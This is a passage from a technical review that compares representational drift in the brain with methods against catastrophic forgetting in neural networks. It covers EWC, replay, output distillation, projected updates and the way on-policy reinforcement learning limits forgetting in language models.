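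Adjustment is easier if the code keeps its relational geometry, the pattern of similarities among the population's responses. In *Coordinated drift of receptive fields during noisy representation learning*, Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2021) modelled neurons whose individual tuning drifted in a coordinated random walk while these similarities stayed stable. A fixed readout can fail under such drift, as it did after the rotation in the two-unit example, but a readout that tracks the drift can work as well as before.

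Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, proposed a way for a readout to track a changing code without feedback about the correct output. It requires redundant inputs and gradual drift. For example, a neuron might fire at one place in a maze because ten of its inputs fire there. If one input stops responding at that place and a different cell starts, the remaining nine still make the neuron fire there. The new input is then active at the same time as the neuron, so Hebbian plasticity strengthens its connection. After all ten original inputs have been replaced this way, the neuron still fires at the same place. If all ten changed at once, the neuron would stop firing there, and Hebbian plasticity could not strengthen the new connections.

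A simulation of a changing neural code replaced the tuning of 100 input cells, one at a time, until the whole population had changed twice. With fixed weights, the readout neuron fired less and less but kept its preferred place. Neurons can compensate for lost input by becoming more sensitive, which is a form of homeostasis (keeping activity near a set level). In the simulation this helped at first, but after enough inputs had changed, the neuron became tuned to a new, random place. Combining homeostasis with Hebbian plasticity preserved the original tuning through both changes of the code.

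Over longer periods this mechanism also fails, because Hebbian plasticity draws readout neurons towards the few places that produce the most variation in their inputs. Making the neurons compete for activity keeps their tuning diverse, but they can still swap tunings. Rule and O'Leary therefore added fixed connections among the readout neurons that store how their activity is normally related. When drift corrupts some neurons' responses, the other neurons help correct them. This worked much better in simulations where the code changed completely as many as ten times.

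The added connections must themselves stay stable, which brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. Rule and O'Leary assume they do, citing relatively stable circuits elsewhere in the brain, but don't explain how the brain would learn or update them. The network also has to reactivate the memory often enough, through practice or replay, to catch errors while they are small. And checking for internal consistency can't reveal every error. On a circular track, which has a rotational symmetry that a T-shaped maze lacks, the whole code can slowly rotate without changing any relation among the neurons, so that each comes to represent the wrong place.

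Godin and Thivierge's learning rule combines internal tracking with feedback. It continually estimates the few directions that account for most of a network's activity and adjusts the readout only within them. In their simulations, it learned with smaller weight changes and tolerated noisier feedback than rules that used every direction. It still requires a target output, and works only if these directions change slowly enough to track.

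### Does drift help learning?

Zaki and Cai list the main views of drift: it may be a defect that the brain has to compensate for, it may make continual learning possible, or it may mark memories with the time they formed. *The brain in motion* (2020) leans towards the view that drift is useful, suggesting that it reflects the flexibility memories need for new experience to update them. Aitken and colleagues compare drift to dropout, which helps artificial networks generalise, and also suggest that drift frees neurons for new tasks.

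Natrajan and Fitzgerald make the most detailed case that drift protects memories. In their model, a neuron is silent if its input is below zero and saturated if it is above a limit. In either state, small changes in its input do not change its output. Drift moves the weights at random among solutions that give the correct output, and more of these solutions have silent or saturated neurons than one might expect.

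Suppose the activities of two neurons must add up to 4, and each neuron is silent when its input is negative and saturates at 5. Inputs of 2 and 2 work, and so do 4 and −10. If both inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the summed output is about 0.7 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The solutions with both neurons active form a line 5.7 units long. If inputs can go as low as −20, the solutions with one silent neuron form two lines with a total length of 40. A random walk along all three lines therefore spends about 88% of its time at the more robust solutions, where one neuron is silent, even though nothing selects for robustness.

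The advantage depends on how far the inputs can range. With a lower limit of −2, the proportion of time that a neuron is silent falls to 41%. Robustness also limits learning, which can't use a neuron that doesn't respond to small changes in its weights. Natrajan and Fitzgerald propose that the brain moves the relevant neurons back into their responsive range before it learns something new. In their simulations, new learning did less damage to old memories when they let the network drift between memories. They acknowledge that it is unclear how a brain would carry out the reset, which in the model uses a transformation that depends on all the inputs at once.

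The model also assumes that drift never leaves the set of correct solutions, so something else must already be preserving the memory. Most of the gain in robustness comes early. The share of responsive neurons falls soon after learning and then levels off, while the identity of those neurons keeps changing. Greater robustness could therefore explain the initial drift, but not why drift continues for weeks in a well-trained mouse.

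The view that drift is a by-product needs fewer assumptions. Noisy synapses, continued learning and fluctuating excitability each produce drift in models, whether or not it benefits the animal. A by-product can be useful, so showing that drift has a benefit in a simulation doesn't show that the brain drifts for that reason. Better evidence would come from slowing drift in an animal and testing whether the animal then forgets more or learns less easily. GoodSmith and colleagues slowed drift in the hippocampus by inhibiting the dentate gyrus, but this inhibition could impair memory in other ways, so the test would need a more selective method.

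## What each method against forgetting holds fixed

The trainer of an artificial network can choose what stays the same. Most methods against forgetting do this by adding a penalty to the objective for the new task:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ·P(θ)

Here L_new is the error on the new data, the penalty P grows as some part of the network moves away from its old state, and λ sets how much the old state matters. The penalty can apply to the weights, the hidden activity or the outputs. Replay instead retrains on old examples, and projection alters each weight update before applying it. Researchers had worked out most of these ideas by 2018, largely on image classifiers, and the language-model methods of 2025 and 2026 adapt them.

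The network with a second input shows how the methods differ. Its output is w₂(w₁x + vz). Training on the old task, in which z was always zero, left the weights at w₁ = 2, v = 0 and w₂ = 3. The new task has one example, x = 1 and z = 1, with a target of 10. Without protection against forgetting, training on that example moves the old answer for x = 1 from 6 to about 8.4.

### Holding the weights

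The simplest protection is to freeze the weights that the old task uses. If w₁ and w₂ are frozen, training raises v to 4/3, which gives the right new answer and leaves the old answer at 6. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, describe a 2016 design that keeps the whole old network and adds new features beside it for each task. This prevents forgetting entirely, but the network keeps growing.

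Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), now common for language models, also starts by freezing a large weight matrix W₀. It then trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, A and B, so the layer uses W₀ + ρBA, where ρ is a fixed scale. The model's behaviour still changes, because the layer computes with the sum. The original behaviour returns only if the adapter is removed, and using a separate adapter for each task requires identifying which task an input belongs to. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a setting in which the model is never given the task's identity. One of their variants keeps training a single adapter. The other merges each task's adapter into the main weights and starts a new one, so no weights stay frozen for longer than a task.

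Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets every weight move but pulls each one back towards its old value θ*ᵢ, more strongly if the old task depends on it:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2)·Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the penalty on changing weights to a set of springs of differing stiffness. They expect it to work because a large network has many solutions to the new task, and one of them is probably close to the old weights. On a series of digit-recognition tasks, giving every spring the same stiffness reduced forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly.

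In the two-input network, v did not affect the output on the old data, so its Fᵢ is zero and EWC does not penalise changes to it. The penalised objective reaches zero only at w₁ = 2, v = 4/3 and w₂ = 3. EWC therefore finds the same solution as freezing, without anyone having to choose which weights to freeze.

The stiffness Fᵢ is the weight's sensitivity, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that published implementations calculate it in several ways, often without saying which. The version he thinks is most common averages gradients over a batch of examples before squaring them, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. On a sequence of five small image tasks, EWC reached 84.9% accuracy with the exact calculation and 83.4% with the batched one, against 69.5% with no protection.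 An exact calculation on only 500 examples gave 84.6%. Some reported results for EWC therefore probably understate its accuracy.

Synaptic intelligence, the method that Zenke and colleagues introduced, estimates importance during training instead of afterwards. If gₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight k, the weight's contribution to reducing the loss is

ωₖ = −∫ gₖ(t)·θ′ₖ(t) dt

where θ′ₖ(t) is the weight's rate of change. The method divides this by the square of the distance Δₖ that the weight travelled, and sums over earlier tasks:

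Ωₖ = Σ ωₖ / (Δₖ² + ξ),  P(θ) = Σₖ Ωₖ(θₖ − θ*ₖ)²

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight moved by 2 and thereby lowered the loss by 6. Its importance is 6/2² = 1.5, so the penalty for moving it all the way back would be 1.5 × 2² = 6, the same as the drop in loss. A weight that started at the right value, and so never moved, gets no protection however much the task depends on it. This could matter for a model that did most of its learning before anyone began measuring importance.

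EWC and synaptic intelligence both remain in use. Van de Ven notes that a large proportion of studies still include EWC as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues use synaptic intelligence, and a version of EWC with a single running penalty, as components of larger methods.

### Why EWC approximates a penalty on outputs

EWC constrains weights, but its formula comes from a measure of functional change. Let p(y|x; θ) be the probability that the network gives output y for input x, and let δ be a small change in the weights. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs is

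KL = E[log p(y|x; θ) − log p(y|x; θ + δ)]

where the average E is over outputs drawn from the old network. Expanding the second term around θ gives

KL ≈ −δᵀE[∇log p] − ½δᵀE[∇²log p]δ

The first term is zero. Since ∇log p equals ∇p/p, its average under p is the sum of ∇p over all outputs, which is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. In the second term, the same argument removes everything except the product of first derivatives:

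E[∇²log p] = −E[(∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ] = −F

So, averaging over the old inputs,

KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ

Benjamin and colleagues use this expansion to connect a penalty on output change to the natural gradient, an older method that scales weight updates by the inverse of F. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive EWC using Bayesian inference. They take the distribution over weights inferred from the old data as the prior for the new task, and approximate it with a bell-shaped distribution centred on the old weights, where F determines how narrow it is. In both derivations, the penalty substitutes for the old task near the old weights, and the trainer can compute it without the old data once F is known.

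EWC then discards the off-diagonal entries of F, which account for weight changes that cancel. It can therefore penalise such changes as heavily as ones that alter the output. In the original two-weight network, with x = 1 and output noise of variance 1, the move from (2, 3) to (2.2, 2.727) leaves the function unchanged. The full formula gives this move a penalty of only about 0.0015. The diagonal version omits the cancelling term of −0.327 and gives 0.33, the same penalty as for raising the second weight alone by 0.41, which changes the output from 6 to about 6.8.

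The diagonal penalty can also be too small. If changes to 1,000 weights each raise the output by 0.01, the output rises by 10. The full formula then gives a penalty of 50, but the diagonal one gives only 0.05. A new task that pushes many weights in a consistent direction could therefore change the output a lot with little penalty.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related problem when they added noise to the weights of a network that played the video game Breakout. Noise added only to weights that were irrelevant according to the Fisher estimate should not have affected the score, but it did as much harm as noise added to every weight, with less on the more important ones. Noise spread equally over all the weights did more harm than either. The diagonal Fisher was therefore a useful guide to importance, but it underestimated the importance of some weights.

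### Anchoring old features

A representational penalty compares the hidden activity of the network in training with that of a frozen copy or a stored record:

P(θ) = average over x of ‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ*)‖²

Anchoring hidden activity lets the weights change, but it protects the output only if the readout is also fixed. If a strong anchor holds the hidden value for x = 1, z = 0 at 2, but the readout weight w₂ and v can change, gradient descent on the new example ends near w₂ = 3.58 and v = 0.79. The old answer rises to about 7.2, even though its hidden value is still 2.

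*Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early method that freezes the final classifier and keeps the features beneath it close to the old ones. Zenke and colleagues class penalties on changes to the final hidden layer as functional methods, together with penalties on changes to outputs. The hidden-layer penalty is considerably stricter, because it also discourages rotations of the features that the readout could have adjusted to without changing the outputs.

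Recent versions differ mainly in which activity they hold fixed. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) adapts a vision-language model to control robots. It runs a frozen copy of the original model on the same images and text, and penalises the mean squared difference between the two models' activity at every decoder layer. *SAE-FD* (2026) passes a language model's activity through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents it as a small number of active features. One penalty limits changes in the overall direction of the features, and another limits changes in the strength of the active ones. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) makes a similar distinction between direction and strength in reinforcement learning, because a penalty on direction alone would let the activity shrink or grow without limit.

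### Matching old outputs

An output penalty lets both weights and hidden activity change. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed theirs for an image classifier whose old training images are no longer available. Before training, they run the new images through the old network and record its probabilities for the old labels. A photograph of a wren might get 60% for one old category and 30% for another, even if neither is right. The network gets a separate output layer for the new labels, and training makes it learn those while still reproducing the recorded probabilities:

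L(θ) = L_new(θ) − λ·Σᵢ p′ᵢ·log q′ᵢ

Here p′ and q′ are the old and current probabilities, softened by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling each set to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%, so the less likely labels count for more. Minimising this sum is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the softened distributions, which is the form *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* uses. Li and Hoiem found that other reasonable measures of similarity worked nearly as well.

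Benjamin and colleagues instead keep some of the old inputs, along with the network's old outputs on them, and penalise the distance between old and current outputs:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2)·‖f(·; θ) − f(·; θ*)‖

They estimate that distance from stored examples, using 1,024 in their main test. Storing examples breaks the strictest rule of sequential learning, but it doesn't necessarily take more memory than EWC, which stores an old value and an importance for every weight. For a small digit classifier, those numbers take up as much space as about 1,465 images.

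In the two-input network, a penalty on the output for x = 1, z = 0 requires only that w₁w₂ = 6. The new task adds the requirement that w₂v = 4. Both requirements hold along a curve that includes (w₁, v, w₂) = (2, 4/3, 3) and (6, 4, 1). At λ = 1, the EWC penalty for moving from the first point to the second would be 80, though the move changes nothing on the old task.

For a language model, the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation*, store a few old prompts without their answers. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the previous model answers them again, and training then penalises

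P(θ) = Σₛ KL(p(·|c, y₁…yₛ₋₁; θ*) ‖ p(·|c, y₁…yₛ₋₁; θ))

where c is the prompt and y the frozen model's answer. If the answers are random samples from the frozen model, the average of this sum is exactly the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. In their tests on Qwen, an ordinary next-token model, the frozen model always chose its most likely token, so the penalty covered a single path per prompt.

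Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a similar KL penalty, computed on answers that the model in training has just written.

*HERD* (Sun, Nguyen and Vu, 2026) sets limits on the KL divergence from two reference models, the previous checkpoint and the original base model. If the previous checkpoint is the only reference, small permitted changes can add up over many tasks. The base model stays fixed, but keeping close to it doesn't preserve tasks learned later. Each reference has its own penalty, whose weight rises only while that reference's limit is exceeded. Sun and colleagues measure the divergence over just the first few tokens of an answer, which often decide its form, and use the value for the worst group of prompts instead of the average.

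### Unprotected inputs

A network can satisfy an output penalty exactly on the inputs where it applies while its function changes elsewhere. Suppose the two-input network uses Learning without Forgetting, with w₂ as the old readout and a separate readout for the new task. The only available input is the new one (x = 1, z = 1), for which the old readout gives 6 before training. With w₁ = 2.5, v = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the old readout still gives 2 × 3 = 6, so the penalty is at its minimum. A new readout weight of 10/3 gives the required 10. But for the old input, where z = 0, the old readout now gives 2 × 2.5 = 5. Feature anchors computed only on new data have the same weakness.

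How much this matters depends on how well the new inputs represent the old ones. Li and Hoiem started from a network with about 57% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its ImageNet accuracy was 56.2% after it learned another set of everyday photographs, but 49.8% when it learned handwritten digits instead. Training on digits and ImageNet together kept the old accuracy at about 57%, so the tasks were compatible, but digits were poor material for testing what the network knew about photographs. In *Keep moving*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) describe this limit geometrically, saying that the method can evaluate the old task only within the span of the new data.

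Storing old prompts narrows the gap. Li and colleagues prove that the average change in a model's answers to old prompts is at most

(average change at the stored prompts) + L·(average distance to the nearest stored prompt)

where L limits how quickly the change can grow with distance. If the change is 0.02 at the stored prompts, L is 0.1 and the average distance is 3, the bound is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all of that comes from prompts nobody stored. The bound is hard to use as a guarantee, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two prompts or to find L for a real model.

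In their own experiments, the Qwen models still laid out their answers to school mathematics problems in the required format after further training. But whether the smaller model still got the answers right varied between runs, and the larger model did worse with the method than without it. Matching the old model also preserves its mistakes, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct.

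EWC also depends on a sample of old inputs, because F is an average over them. It doesn't penalize changes to a weight that matters only for inputs missing from the sample. It does give those inputs some incidental protection, because a weight held in place for the sampled inputs can't move for the others either.

### Replay and projected updates

Replay adds the ordinary training loss on stored or generated old examples:

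L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ·L_old(θ)

Replay with the original labels rewards the network for giving the right answer, whereas an output penalty rewards it for giving its old answer, so with replay the network can improve on the old task. Replay with the original labels also leaves the network more freedom. As Li and colleagues point out, training on one stored sentence doesn't fix the probabilities of the other sentences the model might have written.

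Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the stored data would grow with each task. A network can avoid this storage by generating its own examples. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a frozen copy of the previous model generates 300 question-and-answer sequences before each new task. The model in training learns to match the copy's next-token probabilities on them, so the method is both replay and an output penalty. They combine it with a penalty on output change for the new task's inputs, a penalty on changes to important weights, and merged LoRA. The combination retained far more than any of its parts alone, but only about 35% of what the model had been taught over 100 tasks.

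Projection changes the direction of learning. Gradient Episodic Memory, a 2017 method that Anthes and colleagues describe, uses stored examples to calculate the gradient g_old of the old loss. If the new gradient g conflicts with it, meaning that g·g_old is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − (g·g_old / ‖g_old‖²)·g_old

A stricter version always removes from the update the directions that affect old outputs, even when moving along them would help the old task. In the two-input network, the gradient with respect to (w₁, v, w₂) is (3, 0, 2) for the old output and (3, 3, 2) for the new one. Subtracting from the new gradient its component along the old one leaves (0, 3, 0), so the first update changes only v. Later updates also move w₁ and w₂ slightly, because the removed directions were calculated at the old weights and the gradients change as the weights move. With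 small steps, training ends with the old answer at about 5.98.

Methods differ in which directions they protect. Some protect every direction in which old inputs produced activity. Anthes and colleagues argue that this protects too much, because networks also learn features that the old task doesn't need, and changes in the readout's null space can't harm performance on that task. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the Fisher matrix to determine which updates are perpendicular. The Fisher matrix measures changes in output probabilities, so the length it assigns to a small step doesn't depend on how the network's weights are expressed.

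### Which methods leave room for drift

In the brain, activity changes while performance stays the same. Van der Veldt and colleagues ask which methods would allow this in an artificial network.

| Their verdict | Methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible with drift | task-specific components, such as frozen modules; penalties on weights | they prevent or discourage the changes that would move old representations |
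| Allow drift | projection; replay; penalties on outputs | old activity can move where the readout ignores it, or later layers can adjust to it |
| Could induce drift | resetting weights towards random values; adding noise or diversity | they keep disturbing the network |

The methods in the bottom row are meant to keep networks able to learn, and don't prevent forgetting. Van der Veldt and colleagues therefore expect these methods to produce brain-like drift only when combined with something that maintains performance, such as replay. They don't claim that drift itself helps a network remember.

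Weight penalties limit representational drift but don't rule it out. The more the old outputs depend on a weight, the more strongly EWC penalizes changing it. If the old readout ignores a hidden unit, EWC doesn't penalize changes to the unit's incoming weights, and a new task with its own readout can retrain them freely. The unit's response to old inputs will then drift while the old answers stay the same. EWC does suppress drift that requires several weights to compensate for one another, like the move from (2, 3) to (2.2, 2.727). With a large λ, little drift is possible except in weights that don't affect the old outputs.

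The classification doesn't include feature anchors, although they oppose drift more directly than any method in it. Si and Qin added one to replay to find out what a network loses when its old representations can't move.

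## Which internal changes go with forgetting

A feature anchor holds all of a network's old activity in place, including any part that doesn't affect the old readout. This is worthwhile only if the changes it prevents would have harmed the old task. Anthes and colleagues tested which changes do harm by splitting changes in hidden activity into a part that can affect the old output and a part that can't.

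### Inside and outside the readout range

They gave each task its own readout and froze it when training on that task ended. Any later forgetting therefore had to come from changed activity in the last hidden layer, which all the tasks shared. Let the columns of C be perpendicular unit vectors that span the readout range, and let the columns of N do the same for the null space. A change Δh in the activity for an old input then splits into

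Δh = Δh·CCᵀ + Δh·NNᵀ

CCᵀ gives the part of the movement that lies in the range, and NNᵀ gives the part in the null space. A readout's range has at most one dimension per class. The main network had 128 units in this layer and ten classes in its first task, so the null space had at least 118 dimensions.

Anthes and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten more tasks, each with ten classes from CIFAR-100. They measured stability as the final accuracy on the first task and plasticity as the accuracy on the last. They ran EWC, synaptic intelligence, Learning without Forgetting, replay and Gradient Episodic Memory at many strengths, then compared how far the old activity had moved at settings where the methods were about equally stable.

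When EWC, synaptic intelligence and Learning without Forgetting were strong enough to protect the first task, they reduced movement in both the range and the null space, and the network learned the last task less well. With replay and Gradient Episodic Memory, the network kept the first task and lost no plasticity, although its activity on that task still moved in both subspaces. A larger network trained on five tasks of 40 classes showed the same contrast between EWC and replay.

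Forgetting in this set-up therefore requires movement in the range, but not all such movement causes forgetting. Some of it pushes an old input further from the boundary between classes, and some raises the scores of all the classes equally, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. A method with access to old examples can identify which movements are safe.

The five methods differ in many ways besides how they restrict activity, so Anthes and colleagues also controlled the movement directly. They trained a linear network with 11 hidden units on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9, and multiplied each update to the hidden weights by

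A = αCCᵀ + βNNᵀ

With α = 0 and β = 1, the network could learn only in the null space. It retained the old digits about as well as a network whose hidden weights were frozen, and it learned the new ones as well as a network with no restriction. Lowering β made learning worse without improving stability. Part of that loss came from slower learning, because a smaller β shrinks the update and training always lasted 30 passes through the data. The old readout occupied at most five of the 11 dimensions, which left enough room for the new task, but a long series of tasks would fill such a small layer.

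Earlier layers of a deep network have no readout of their own, so Anthes and colleagues estimated the harmful directions in those layers from the gradients of the old task's loss. Keeping updates out of those directions preserved performance on the old task almost completely and impaired new learning only slightly. Restricting the remaining directions as well impaired it far more. The estimates go out of date as the weights change, so they had to be recomputed from old data every 200 steps. A learner without its old data couldn't do that, which is why Anthes and colleagues offer the technique mainly as a diagnostic tool.

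### Drift with and without protection

Si and Qin tracked old representations over longer task sequences. They trained ResNet-18 image networks on 20 tasks with no protection against forgetting, with EWC, with Learning without Forgetting, or with replay of 300 stored images per class, using ten networks for each condition.

Without protection, the network learned each new task and quickly lost the earlier ones. Replay preserved the old tasks best, even though the representations drifted, faster in later layers than in early ones. Learning without Forgetting was intermediate in both retention and drift. At the strength Si and Qin used, EWC nearly froze the representations, but the network learned later tasks poorly.

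In a recurrent network trained on cognitive tasks without replay, performance on most old tasks dropped to near chance, and the network's states at distant checkpoints were almost uncorrelated. The states changed less when replay prevented this forgetting, but the change was still large, with the correlation falling to 0.59. Replay also preserved the organisation of a trial, in that states from the same phase, such as waiting or responding, still resembled one another across checkpoints.

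To vary drift within a single method, Si and Qin added a feature anchor to replay. The anchor applied to the activity that first-task images evoked in the last two of the image network's four stages. Strengthening it reduced drift and left first-task accuracy about the same, but lowered accuracy on new tasks. Replay was already protecting the first task, so the anchor could do little to improve accuracy on it.

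The anchor may have hampered learning because it restrained movement in both the range and the null space. Si and Qin didn't separate the two, so their experiment can't confirm this explanation. They also accept that the penalty may have hampered learning for other reasons, and that a different anchor might hamper it less. Drift may help a network keep learning, or it may just be an unavoidable result of the weight changes learning requires.

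The comparison between methods is weaker evidence than the anchoring experiment. Si and Qin caution that they did not match the methods for old-task retention, new-task learning or total weight movement. Their EWC networks had a single, very strong penalty, so the results show the effect of nearly freezing the weights rather than the effect of EWC in general. EWC and Learning without Forgetting also did not work reliably in the recurrent network, so the ranking of methods is based on one architecture. Anthes and colleagues partly address these limitations by comparing methods at equal stability, and they also found that EWC restricted old activity more than replay did.

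### Three levels of change in the same runs

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared weights, hidden activity and outputs as predictors of forgetting. They started from a difference between two ways of training a language model further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce supplied answers, while in reinforcement learning (RL) the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. RL is on-policy when the current version of the model generates those answers.

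Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL left performance on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while SFT reduced it. The reduction was largest when the model was trained on mathematics. For SFT on the science questions, the trade-off was similar at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

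The researchers needed far more training runs than were practical with a language model to find out which internal change explained the gap, so they studied a smaller version of the problem. They first trained a three-layer network on two tasks, using 500 images for each. The tasks were to classify items of clothing and to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 6. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and recorded how much it forgot about clothing. By varying the learning rate and including intermediate checkpoints, they collected about 500 results for each training method.

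The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve accounts for.

| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights | Fisher-weighted distance | 0.58 |
| Weights | spectral norm (the greatest stretch the change can produce) | 0.58 |
| Hidden activity | sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Hidden activity | Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
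| Outputs on the new task | Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Outputs on the new task | total variation (half the summed absolute changes) | 0.80 |
| Outputs on the new task | reverse KL, from new to old | 0.93 |
| Outputs on the new task | forward KL, from old to new | 0.96 |

A single curve relating forgetting to forward KL fitted the runs from every training method. Similarly, individual training steps that changed the digit outputs more, measured by KL, tended to point more towards higher loss on clothing.

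The unweighted sum's poor result is unsurprising, because it ignores how much each weight matters. The Fisher-weighted distance's result is more informative, since Shenfeld and colleagues computed it from old-task inputs and it still reached only 0.58. This may be because the measure is reliable only for small weight changes. They also found that rounding explained the popular observation that RL changes only a few weights. The usual 16-bit number format is too coarse to register very small updates. In 32-bit format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

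For hidden activity, each training method had its own curve, so the same amount of movement went with different amounts of forgetting. This is expected if raw distance adds harmless movement in the null space to harmful movement in the range. Nobody measured movement in the range separately in these runs, so the figures of 0.52 and 0.55 apply to raw distance, not to representational stability in general. A measure of relational geometry may predict forgetting better. On Wikipedia paragraphs, a variant of CKA that uses only each input's nearest neighbours gave a similarity to the original language model of 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. But that result compares two training methods and doesn't test whether geometry predicts forgetting from run to run.

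Measuring outputs is not enough either, since Euclidean distance between the output probabilities did no better than the measures of weights and activity. KL divergence depends on ratios between probabilities, so it reflects changes that barely affect Euclidean distance, such as an unlikely answer becoming twenty times less likely.

### Why on-policy learning changes outputs less

Suppose the original network, when shown an even digit, gives 16% probability to each even label and 4% to each odd one, so it is right 80% of the time. Further training could raise this to 99% in several ways. In each row below, every label not mentioned gets 0.2%.

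| After training | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 19.8% on each even label | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 49.2% on 0 and 49.2% on 4 | 2.34 | 1.05 |
| 98.2% on 0 | 3.11 | 1.72 |

All three networks are equally accurate, but they lie at very different distances from the original. The labels determine which one SFT approaches. In one version of the experiment, every even digit was labelled 0, and in another, each was randomly labelled 0 or 4.

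A simple form of RL samples answers from the network, throws away the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Throwing away the odd labels leaves 20% on each even label, because the filter doesn't alter the proportions among the correct answers. Let p be the original distribution and p(S) its probability of a correct answer. For any distribution q that is always correct,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p filtered) − log p(S)

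The last term is the same for every q, so the filtered distribution is the closest one that is always correct. Here its divergence is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated filtering and refitting leads to the closest fully successful policy the model can represent.

The proof requires conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, including almost exact refits. An ordinary gradient step raises the likelier of two correct answers faster than the other, so RL can also concentrate on one of them. The theorem concerns reverse KL, but forward KL was a slightly better predictor. The argument is therefore best read as an explanation of a tendency.

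The experiments support that tendency more directly. On the science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives that differed in whether they were on-policy and whether they penalised wrong answers. Both on-policy objectives changed the outputs less and caused less forgetting, whereas penalising wrong answers made little difference. In the small network, SFT on labels drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the network's original one caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network matched RL. So the distribution a network ends up with seems to matter more than the algorithm that produced it.

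Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also trace RL's advantage to on-policy data, but explain it differently. They simulated a model whose outputs have two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on outside examples of the new task took probability from the old peak, reducing its overlap with the target by 0.12. Training on the model's own samples moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if training can change only the balance between two fixed peaks, fitting only new examples drives the old peak's weight to zero.

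In Chen and colleagues' simulation, training the model on its own samples (on-policy training) lost its advantage when the model had only one peak. It then reduced overlap by 0.70, compared with 0.64 for training on outside examples. Even with two peaks, the model began to forget during on-policy training when the new target was far away.

### Exceptions in language models

For language models, the quadratic fit between forward KL and forgetting had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the remaining scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Chen and colleagues found exceptions that are harder to dismiss. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on other tasks. For two of the smaller models, they also estimated forward KL on the new task from 100 examples.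 Across the 18 combinations of model, task and training method, forward KL had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a linear rather than a quadratic fit.

The table shows the results for general knowledge and arithmetic. Each cell gives the KL divergence and then the drop in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT on the model's own correct answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | RL |
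|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

RL has the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence has less forgetting in all four rows. (For instruction following it had more.) Divergences are not comparable across tasks. RL on arithmetic produced a divergence of 70.6 in Llama without harming it, while SFT on knowledge questions produced a divergence of only 3.0 in Qwen and lowered its score by 14 points. Pooling the tasks may therefore make the correlation look weaker than it is within one task. Shenfeld and colleagues' small-network result concerned a single new task, and *Denser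 ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relationship only for models with equal success on the new task.

In the first column of results, SFT on the original model's own correct answers caused a great deal of forgetting. It should have caused very little, because sampling from the original model and keeping only the correct answers gives the always-correct distribution closest to that model. The measured divergences weren't small either, so training towards a nearby distribution evidently doesn't guarantee that the model ends up near it. Chen and colleagues used at most five answers per prompt, and a model can fit such a small sample too closely. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

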